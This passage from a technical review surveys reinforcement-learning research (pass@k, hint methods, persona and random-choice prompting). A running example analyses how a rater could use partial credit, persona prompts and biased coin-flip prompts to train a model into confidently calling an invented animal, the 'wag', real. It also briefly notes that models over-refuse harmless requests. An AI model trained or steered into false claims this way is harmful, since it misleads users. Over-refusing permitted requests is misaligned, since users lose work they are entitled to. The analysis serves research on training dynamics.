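Every version that started at 3.5% or more ended above 90%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then improved quickly, as expected from the S-shaped growth curve.

The unmodified models differ in size and family as well as in starting rate, so comparisons within a row better isolate the effect of the starting rate. The boosted version of Qwen2-1.5B went from 7.96% to 92.5%, while the unmodified version went from 0.31% to 0.71%. The boosted version had also practised writing movie quotes in general, so the starting rate isn't the only difference between the two.

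In Clay and colleagues' table, Qwen3-1.7B rises from 0.48% to 10.0% under this reward, although they write that it "failed entirely". This is a 20-fold increase and, in log-odds, more than half the distance from 0.48% to 50%. By the two-way rule, the push at 10% is about 19 times as strong as at 0.48%. A longer run would therefore probably have trained the behaviour fully, unless the KL penalty was limiting the change.

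If a model never writes the sentence in $n$ samples, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about $3/n$, which is 0.03% for 10,000 samples. Runs of this length found nothing to reward in the suppressed versions or the unmodified Qwen3-8B, but much longer runs might have.

### Leading a model with partial credit

Clay and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that was higher the fewer characters they would have to insert, delete or change to turn the output into the target. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B now reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0%, as did all the suppressed versions.

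Partial credit made a bigger difference on a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$, which gives one family of 51 solutions and another of 67. Both families contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and the natural mistake is to count (0, 0) twice and get 118.

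A second model checked each attempt for five steps of the solution. The first step earned 0.05 and the last earned 0.25. A final answer of 118 earned 0.6, and 117 earned 1. Attempts that kept repeating the same reasoning or didn't give a final answer in the required format lost marks.

The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 3.92% correctly before training. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, while training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. The boosted version started at 26.6% and reached about 86% with either reward. Clay and colleagues measured these rates on only 128 samples, so the rise to 10.2% means going from 5 correct answers to 13, but the difference between 10.2% and 92.2% is far too large to be chance.

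The outcome doesn't depend only on the starting rate. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that began at 3.52% on the movie quote reached 99.9%, while a model that began at 3.92% on the AIME problem stalled near 10%, possibly because a correct AIME solution contains hundreds of words, few of which made it correct, so the model learns less from each success.

A rater can reach rare outputs without a special prompt by giving partial credit. Suppose that under the bare prompt one answer in a hundred says wags might exist, one in a hundred of those calls them probably real, and one in a hundred of those describes them with full confidence. The confident description then appears once in a million samples. If the rater first rewards answers that say wags might exist, each group of eight samples has about an 8% chance of containing one. Once such answers are common, one sample in a hundred will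 call wags probably real, and the rater can reward that next.

A customer's reward function can give this kind of credit automatically. A user with a thumbs-up button would have to raise their standard over time, which takes many more votes and works only if the developer updates the model between stages. Clay and colleagues used fixed formulas and did not test a rater whose standard changes.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model". Their results support a weaker claim, because every model that learned the target from partial credit had already produced it in at least 0.3% of samples. On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward climbed to about 0.6 while its share of correct answers stayed at 0%. They take this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But answering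 118 also earns a reward of 0.6, so partial credit may have taught the model to settle on this near miss.

A separate experiment used random rewards, which carry no information about what the rater wants. Training OLMo 3 this way on 100 mathematics prompts cut its score on grade-school mathematics from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. So even with random rewards, the choice of prompts determined which abilities were damaged.

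### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

Clay and colleagues present their partial-credit results as a challenge to a popular view, which is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Most of the evidence for that view uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Researchers usually draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this estimate over the problems:

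$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that answers a problem correctly in 2 of 256 samples scores 0.8% on it at $k=1$ and 75% at $k=128$. As $k$ increases, the score shifts from measuring reliability to measuring the range of problems the model can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solve more problems than the models they started from when given few attempts ($k$) at each problem, but that the starting models overtake them when $k$ reaches the tens or hundreds. On held-out competition problems, 450 steps of GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the trained version solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the starting model solved those 19 and four more.

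Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since AIME answers are whole numbers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems, the starting model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Programming problems, where guessing hardly ever passes the tests, gave similar results. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that at an astronomically large $k$ even random tokens would include a correct solution, so they limit their claim to realistic numbers of samples, up to 1,024.

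The result was different when a stronger model wrote the training text. A model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every $k$. I think this is the best support for the belief that a rater has to supply outputs to add anything.

Two other papers found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely token, got right only after training. Before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

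Some of the replies measure something different. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their starting models up to $k=16$, which is below the range where Yue and colleagues saw most of the crossovers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports more consistent gains in pass@256 than ordinary training gives. Its method adds a little guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability, so it shows what happens when outside help makes success reachable.

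### Separating finishing from new solutions

A trained model can also score higher just because it finishes more answers within the token limit, since evaluators count unfinished answers as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) splits the pass@1 gains of 20 released models into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and solving new problems, which Yang calls reach. A problem counts towards reach if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Yang then subtracts the reverse cases, where only the starting model succeeded.

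At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each of 121 of them. The starting model solved 87. After reading the rest, Yang judged that only 5 of the 144 were real physics successes that the starting model had not matched.

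This may not be a general limit, for two reasons. Nearly all the starting models had already learned long-form reasoning, often from a stronger model's text, so they may have had less left to gain. The definition of reach also excludes problems where the starting model never succeeded but left some attempts unfinished. Counting those problems would give ProRL v2, which was trained for unusually long, a reach of 6.7 points on physics. Its developers had reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve, and ProRL v2 accounts for two of Yang's five real successes.

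### Which tokens change

At the token level, *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO rarely promoted very unlikely tokens, and that SimpleRL, a more conservative training recipe, almost never did. With both methods, at positions that training changed heavily, more than 80% of the tokens the trained model ranked first had been among the starting model's top three.

The researchers then swapped tokens between the two models during generation. Inserting about 38 of the SimpleRL model's tokens into each of the starting model's answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to 25%, which matched the SimpleRL model. Inserting about 29 of the starting model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers removed the gain. A few token choices therefore account for most of the improvement. The remaining choices could still matter for learning, and the researchers note that the rare promotions of unlikely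 tokens may matter too.

A text can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. If the starting model gave each of 38 inserted tokens a probability of 0.2, it would generate all 38 about three times in $10^{27}$ attempts. This matters little in mathematics, because many other texts reach the same answer, but it matters much more to a rater who wants one exact paragraph.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 120 AIME problems. They sampled from the starting model but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

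At $k=256$, the starting and trained models solved about the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), while the mixture solved 67.5%. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't show, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the trained model found solutions unavailable to the starting model. The mixture is a third system, and a finite number of samples can't include everything a model can write.

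### Predicting gains from the starting model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of training depends on what the starting model can already do, so the dispute has no single answer. The starting model might occasionally produce complete solutions, or it might have all the necessary skills but never combine them. Qu mentions earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models new combinations of skills they already had.

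To control both factors, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds. Qu trained three small models on the separate operations, gave some versions examples of combinations, and then ran the same GRPO training on all of them.

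Models that had learned both operations performed them almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out combinations in 64 attempts at each. Two of the three models learned nothing from GRPO. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 100 examples of combinations, GRPO raised its score from 6.4% to 45.2%. Another version of that model was trained on the second operation only within 300 examples of combinations. GRPO raised its pass@1 from 0.3% to 17.2% and its pass@64 from 3.3% to 37.6%, so training can increase the number of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts.

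The third model, Gemma-3-1B, also started with no successes on the held-out problems, yet GRPO raised its success rate on them to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These occasional successes were enough to start the learning, which then carried over to problems where Qu had seen no success. A rater who sees a low average rate across prompts may therefore still have a few prompts on which the model sometimes produces the wanted output. However, all of Qu's prompts asked for the same kind of task, which makes transfer easier than it would be between a role-play request and a factual question.

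### From solutions to claims

Nearly all of these measurements come from problems with a right answer, where a model needs skill to earn the reward. A model that can't solve a physics problem may lack the method, but one that never calls wags real already knows how to describe an animal and only assigns this description a low probability. Evidence that training rarely adds new methods is therefore only weakly relevant to whether raters can change a model's opinions or factual claims.

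The loss of variety that lowers pass@256 is a drawback for someone who wants a model to solve many kinds of problems, but a rater who wants the same answer about wags every time is trying to remove the alternatives.

However, a false claim may conflict with much else that the model has learned, and none of these experiments measures how much that conflict would hinder training. The movie quote is the closest comparison to a false claim, because writing it required no reasoning. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never wrote the quote in 10,000 samples, although it could presumably have copied it from a prompt.

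## How far prompts change what a model outputs

A rater can get an output that the model would otherwise almost never produce by dictating the text, as with the movie quote. The rater can also give the model a role to play or ask it to choose between options at random. These requests differ greatly in how much of the output they leave to the model, and a short calculation quantifies the difference.

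### Counting what the prompt supplies

Minus the logarithm of a probability, taken to base 2, gives a cost in bits. An output with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. For an output $y$, a sampling prompt $s$ and a bare prompt $b$, the number of bits that the prompt supplies is

$$\log_2 \pi(y \mid s) - \log_2 \pi(y \mid b)$$

Suppose the rater wants a particular 30-token sentence about real wags, and that its tokens have an average surprisal of 4 bits under the bare prompt, which corresponds to a probability of one in 16. The sentence then has a total surprisal of 120 bits, so the model would write it about once in $10^{36}$ samples. The rater now puts it in the prompt beside a sentence that calls wags imaginary, and asks the model to pick one at random and repeat it. The wanted sentence's surprisal falls to about 1 bit, so the prompt accounts for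 119 bits of the reduction. The vote accounts for at most 1 bit, because a vote with two possible values can't carry more information than that. If the model picks one of the sentences 85% of the time, the vote carries only 0.61 bits on average.

Votes alone could not have determined the whole sentence, because choosing the best of $n$ samples supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 3 bits for a group of eight. But the prompt also came from the rater, so the rater determined the sentence without supplying or editing an output.

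The measure is the negative logarithm of Agrawal and colleagues' importance weight, which would be $2^{-119}$ for this sentence. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. It compares the log-probability of the same call in two contexts and attributes between 14 and 31 bits of the difference to copying, for six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

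The bits measure where an output came from, which differs from how much the model learns from it. Copied words account for most of the 119 bits, but they produce almost no gradient if the instruction stays in the prompt during the update.

### Direct instructions

Developers train chat models to do what the prompt asks, so an instruction raises the probability of compliant words throughout the output. Models almost always follow very simple instructions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to always output 5, and it always did.

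A model asked to repeat a text can use a more specific mechanism. Parts of the network called induction heads find an earlier place in the context where the last few tokens also occurred, and raise the probability of the token that came next there. Once the model has copied the first few words of a paragraph about wags, the matching passage in the prompt makes the next word almost certain. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copy random strings almost flawlessly this way. The same models often stop too early or keep going too long when they copy long runs of one letter, where every position looks like its neighbours.

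Other repetitive text causes similar trouble. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python code, using inputs with many repeated stretches. All three models failed on a substantial share of these inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. Ordinary prose has few such repeats, so the problem shouldn't much affect a rater who dictates a paragraph.

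Copying a passage from a long document is harder than copying a paragraph from a short prompt. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as correct only if every character matched.

| Model | Contracts | Scientific articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |

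DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested, scored only 56% on the contract task, which required finding the right clauses and putting them into a structured format as well as copying them. Fine-tuning on such tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.3% to 96.5%, so the low scores probably reflect trouble with the whole task more than an inability to copy.

Many of the failures were partial successes. In one random key, the model changed a capital P to a lowercase p but got the surrounding characters right. In another case it stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, and in others it kept writing past the end of the passage. A rater who wants the model to call wags real can accept a wrong letter, and can downvote a bad copy and try again.

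Exact copying gets harder as the text gets longer. If the model copies each token correctly with a probability of 0.999, as in the earlier example, it copies a 100-token paragraph without error 90% of the time and a 1,000-token text 37% of the time.

### Role-play and personas

A persona prompt describes a speaker, and the model fills in what that speaker would write. Suppose the rater asks for an answer from a field naturalist who has studied wags for years, and 90% of the answers then call the wag real, up from one in a million. The claim's surprisal falls from 19.9 bits to 0.15, so the prompt supplies nearly all of the claim. The 30-token sentence from before might still have a surprisal of 80 bits, because a naturalist could describe a wag in many ways. The prompt would then supply 40 bits of the wording, and the model and the sampler would supply the other 80. A persona prompt is therefore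 enough for a rater who cares only about the claim.

A persona in the prompt can make a model give the same answer almost every time. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas built from race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and asked it opinion-survey questions with five possible answers. They ran each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times. In 57% of the pairs the answer never changed, and in 80% GPT-4o gave the same answer more than 90% of the time.

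It is harder to predict which answer a persona will give. Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas differed significantly on 27 of 50 questions. The gap between them had the same direction as the gap between real respondents on 64% of questions, compared with about half by chance. A rater may therefore need to try several personas or state the character's beliefs in the persona.

Personas can also add things the rater didn't ask for. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes stories in which models asked for a Black protagonist filled the text with a few dialect words, such as "finna". If a rater upvotes such a story for its plot, the vote also reinforces the caricature.

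Rewording the question brings back some variety. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the persona description to different parts of the prompt. With these changes, the two kinds of persona differed on 33 of the 50 questions, and the gap between them was in the same direction as the real one on 76%. Rewording could help someone who votes in many separate conversations, but it helps less in GRPO, since each wording may still produce eight identical answers.

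### Choosing at random

Prompting a model to choose at random should give the rater some outputs to reward and others to compare them with. The sampler provides the randomness, but the model has to give each option the right probability, and models trained to follow instructions are bad at this.

In experiments by Jang and colleagues, published in July 2026, GPT-4o answered "heads" in 85% of 200 coin flips. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when asked for one from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When told to output A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it output A in all 200 calls.

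The same bias appears when the choice is part of a longer text. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over four positions. GPT-4o put it in position B 46.8% of the time and in position D 5.5% of the time. They also asked for descriptions of people in coats of seven equally common colours, and Llama-3.3-70B made 96% of the coats green. They then tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. With 1,000 separate calls for each distribution, ten of the models matched none of them. Results improved somewhat when one reply contained all 1,000 values, perhaps because the model could correct for what it had already written, but the best model still matched only 40% of the distributions.

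*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tests models on 448 problems that call for random answers, including named distributions to sample from, short programs with random results and lists to shuffle. A model passes a problem if a statistical test finds no clear difference between 100 of its answers and correct random draws. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 32.64% of the problems, compared with 15.18% for GPT-5.4 and 4.70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

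Models can often describe a distribution accurately but fail to sample from it. Jang and colleagues compared eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one sample at a time with two ways of asking it to describe the distribution. They measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The average error was 0.43 to 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could usually name a distribution and its parameters. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, its probability of outputting heads was 67.8%. But this small model did no better when it wrote out a list of probabilities, so the advantage of describing may depend on the model or on how the request is phrased.

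Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B was 5 percentage points away from an even split when simulating a fair coin. The instruction-tuned version was 41 points away, a split of about 91 to 9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same side every time. In the OLMo-2 family, the average error grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. When asked for a random digit, the model put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its original version put no more than 14% on any digit.

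Higher sampling temperatures flatten the probabilities, but often not enough. Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 between the raw scores of the top two options, or odds of over a million to one. Turning such a gap into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows at most 2.

### Making the choice fairer

Changing a prompt's wording helps a little. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on 101 coins with different biases. The average error ranged from 12 to 25 percentage points across four descriptions of the same coin, and the best description differed between models. The order of the options can also matter. When Gu and colleagues reordered a list of game moves, the moves the model chose most often changed.

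Xiao and colleagues got better results with verbalized rejection sampling. A computer flips a fair coin and puts the result in a prompt along with the target probabilities, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects it, the computer flips again. The method reduced the average error for Llama-3.1-70B from about 20 points to 6, and it more than halved the error in most cases across four models. When the target is also a fair coin, though, the model should accept every flip, so the computer's flip alone determines the output.

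Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could then choose evenly among ten digits, because they only had to work out which tenth of the range the number fell in.

The fix by Arabi and colleagues, from September 2026, changes the model itself. It uses GRPO but rewards an answer for being too rare in its group. If an answer $x$ should have probability $q(x)$ and makes up a fraction $\hat{p}(x)$ of the other samples in the group, its reward is

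$$2\,\bigl(q(x) - \hat{p}(x)\bigr)$$

If a fair coin gives six heads in a group of eight samples, each head has five other heads among the remaining seven and scores −0.43. Each tail has one other tail and scores +0.71. About one GPU-hour of this training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1% for the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. It also removed 36% of the error on kinds of distribution not used in training, and it left the model's general abilities almost unchanged. Although this wasn't its purpose, the training would also give raters more evenly balanced choices to vote on.

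### Why a biased coin is good enough

A rater doesn't need the two options to be equally likely. By the two-way rule, the push on the wanted option falls slowly as the split becomes uneven, and for a given split it is the same whether that option is common or rare. The table applies the rule to some of the splits above.

| Split | Example | Push, compared with an even split | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
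|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | A fair coin | 100% | 99% |
| 85–15 | GPT-4o, coin flip | 51% | 73% |
| 91–9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, coin flip | 33% | 53% |
| 97–3 | GPT-4o, 7 or another number from 1 to 10 | 12% | 22% |
| 100–0 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coin flip | 0% | 0% |

Even when a model splits 85–15 between two options, training can push it toward one of them more than 100,000 times as strongly as when that option starts at a rate of one in a million. A rater who compares two answers at a time would see both options in about a quarter of the pairs. A user who wants to upvote only the rarer option would see it about once in seven attempts.

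Only the last row describes a real obstacle, and the rater can often avoid it by swapping the options or rewording the request. The vote-only experiment by Hillel and colleagues relies on a random choice of this kind.

For training, the rater is better off with a biased choice that varies from sample to sample than with a fair one that the prompt determines. If the prompt contains a random number to make the choice fair, that number almost completely determines a capable model's choice. All eight samples in a GRPO group share the prompt, so they would tend to make the same choice and earn the same reward. With single votes and the instruction kept for the update, the word that settles the choice would then have almost no gradient.

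As the rater's votes train the model to favour "real" under the sampling prompt, the split moves towards 100–0. The outputs then vary less, so later votes have less effect on the model.

### What prompts fail to elicit

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and if a model refuses a request every time, the rater has no answer to reward. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a refusal rate of 74.4%. If every sample had that chance of being a refusal, 91% of groups of eight samples would still contain at least one answer. But 74.4% is an average over many requests, and the model may refuse some of them every time.

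Models can also refuse harmless requests. Hu and colleagues describe models that refuse safe requests containing words like "kill", so rewording may be enough to get an answer. The wag is an easy case because models are unlikely to refuse a request for a paragraph about an invented animal.

Models also differ in how well they follow ordinary instructions. Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 51% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. The score fell to 28% after they used supervised learning to train the model to match probability distributions, so a prompt that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to use the current time in code for generating random numbers, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left it out.

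A model may be unable to produce an output even when the prompt fully determines it. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a random-number generator and its starting value, then asked for the resulting digit without letting them run the code. Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly 21% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 97.5% of the time. Larger models also failed on a more complex generator because it required them to multiply very large numbers.

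In such cases the prompt supplies few bits of information, although in principle it contains everything needed. Asking for a correct proof, or for an answer in the voice of a great mathematician, helps even less, because the prompt contains none of the steps. A rater who wants such an output has to put part of the solution in the prompt, as methods that add hints to hard problems do.

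## Experiments that add hints to prompts during reinforcement learning

Training on very hard mathematics problems stalls, as does training on real wags under the bare prompt, because every advantage is zero when every sample fails. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common this is. Over a full GRPO run, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed every attempt at 40.2% of its training problems, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

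Designers add hints to the sampling prompt so that some samples succeed. A hint is part of a solution or advice on how to find one. The reward still depends on the answer. The designers test the trained model without hints, so the test scores measure how much of the learning transfers to the prompt alone.

Hints help most when successes are scarce. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), three hint methods were tested on mathematics problems that include images. When rewards were sparse, they beat GRPO by 10.4 to 11.4 percentage points on a held-out test. In earlier rounds of the same project, the share of groups with no success fell from about 77% to 30% during training, which left little room for hints to improve results.

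### Starting partway through a solution

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, it took a human-written solution and looked for the shortest opening section from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. If no opening worked, it used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The guided prompt contained the problem, the opening and an instruction to continue from there.

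The researchers then ran GRPO on an equal mix of versions of the problems with and without guidance. The guidance stayed in the training prompt, and the model never trained on the human text as an output.

The researchers had first tried three methods without guidance. A bonus for less predictable output made the model's text increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems. Allowing larger updates on rare successes had much the same effect. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts made the results worse, since there is still nothing to reward when all the attempts fail.

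Adding easier problems also did harm, as the table shows. The table lists pass@1 and then pass@16 scores on the hard training problems, tested without guidance. The starting model scored 0.6% on pass@1 and 7.4% on pass@16.

| Training problems | Trained without guidance | Trained with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6%, 32.9% | 15.5%, 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2%, 23.8% | 14.3%, 38.9% |
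| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2%, 25.1% | 14.0%, 36.4% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to ray interference, in which training mostly improves performance on problems that already earn rewards, and this holds back progress on the others. In an experiment with two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while adding a closely related easy problem helped slightly.

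When the training set contained only hard problems, guidance added just two points to pass@1. The starting model's pass@1 of 0.6% was evidently high enough for ordinary GRPO to start learning. Guidance helped much more when easy problems competed with the hard ones for updates, which is closer to how developers usually train models. Some of the skill also carried over to new problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the training set, guidance raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, from 60.1% to 70.4%.

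Training the model to output the solutions worked far worse than supplying them in prompts. Supervised training on the full human solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard problems and reduced the model's AIME 2025 score from 48% to 34%. Supervised training on the same openings, each followed by a correct ending that the model had written, gave 5.1% on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions disrupts the model's reasoning because their style of reasoning is so different from its own.

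### Why the skill carries over

Qu and colleagues call their explanation stitching. The model can finish a hard problem from some intermediate points often enough to earn rewards, but it rarely reaches those points without guidance. Guided samples start from such a point, so the model can learn from the rewards how to finish. To solve the problem without guidance, it then only has to reach a similar point by itself. Models that reason at length often rework earlier steps, so guided samples also include steps near the start of the problem that the model can reach unaided.

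To test this, the researchers changed the instruction to require the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the guidance. The model then solved more of the problems with guidance but fewer of those without it. In the example they analysed, a model trained with the original instruction reused ideas from the guidance when it worked unaided, while one trained with the changed instruction took a different route.

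The result supports the stitching explanation, although the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways. It also fits the earlier argument about copied text, because the new instruction discouraged both exact copying and rewording, and reworded steps would contribute more gradient than exact copies.

The mix of prompts probably also matters. Half the prompts had no hints, so transfer from the hinted prompts only had to make the model solve problems without hints often enough for rewards to reinforce those successes directly.

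### How much help to give

The $p(1-p)$ rule implies that a hint should bring the success rate close to one half. Liao and colleagues prove that a group is also most likely to contain both successes and failures at this rate. The right amount of help therefore changes as the model improves.

In one method, the model writes its own hints. It first attempts a problem eight times without help. If every attempt fails, the model receives a reference solution written by DeepSeek-R1 and turns it into a short plan that describes the procedure. It then tries eight more times with the plan in the prompt. If those attempts all fail too, it writes a more detailed plan and tries again, up to a third level of detail. Training uses the first group of attempts that contains a success, with any plan still in the prompt.

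The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, measured without hints. LUFFY replaces one of the model's samples with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, and Scaf-GRPO uses hints written by GPT-5.2.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 |
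| Self-hinting | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Self-hinting beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points. These differences are small, and each score comes from the best of several checkpoints, but the order of the methods is still informative. Inserting a stronger model's outputs made two of the three models worse than before training, and hints from a stronger model did no better than training without hints. Liao and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2's hints revealed too much.

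In a separate experiment with very hard training problems, new hints written throughout training beat a fixed set of ten hints per problem by 2.0 points on the benchmarks. The main drawback is time, since self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. A faster version, which adjusts the hints' level of detail once per pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept part of the gain.

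*ADHint* (2025) reports a similar optimum for partial solutions. Revealing about 20% of the solution worked best and kept average rewards between 0.5 and 0.7. Longer hints made success too easy and biased the updates.

Hints have also reached large commercial models. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 received the opening part of a reasoning trace with its hard training problems. The fraction revealed at training step $t$ was

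$$p_{\text{hint}} = p_{\text{initial}}\, e^{-\gamma\, t\, c}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of fading and $c$ is the model's pass@k on that problem before reinforcement learning. Hints fade five times as fast on a problem with a pass@k of 0.5 as on one with 0.1. The stated aim is for the model eventually to work without help, but by this formula a problem that the model never solved beforehand keeps its full hint throughout. The detailed analyses in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* concern other design choices, so they don't show how much the hints contributed.

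### Penalizing hints that do the work

A model can often succeed with a hint yet learn nothing useful for solving the problem without it. To address this, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second model to write hints whose benefits carry over to the unhinted problem. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, their method, HiLL, gives the hint writer the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution. The hint writer produces four hints, and the main model makes eight attempts with each. The attempts made with the highest-scoring hint replace the failed group, and the hint writer learns from the scores of all four hints.

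A hint's score is the chance that it produces a mixed group, multiplied by a factor that falls as hint reliance rises. Hint reliance is the amount of information that the hint supplies to a correct output, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

Xia and colleagues prove that if the success rate with the hint is $p_s$ and the average reliance of correct outputs is $\bar\rho$, the success rate without the hint is at least $p_s e^{-\bar\rho}$. This bound applies to the model before the update, so it shows that the model already had some chance of finding such solutions without the hint, but not that training on them will help.

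On the benchmarks in the table above, removing HiLL's reliance penalty lowered its score from 24.6 to 23.7 with Llama-3.2-3B and from 44.2 to 42.7 with Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty thus accounts for roughly a third of HiLL's advantage over GRPO with Llama and half with Qwen.

The penalty also made the hints shorter and vaguer. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, HiLL's 18-word hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and 13% of attempts succeeded. Without the penalty, the hint writer set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words, and 38% succeeded. Hints that helped less led to better transfer, which fits the earlier prediction about looser instructions.

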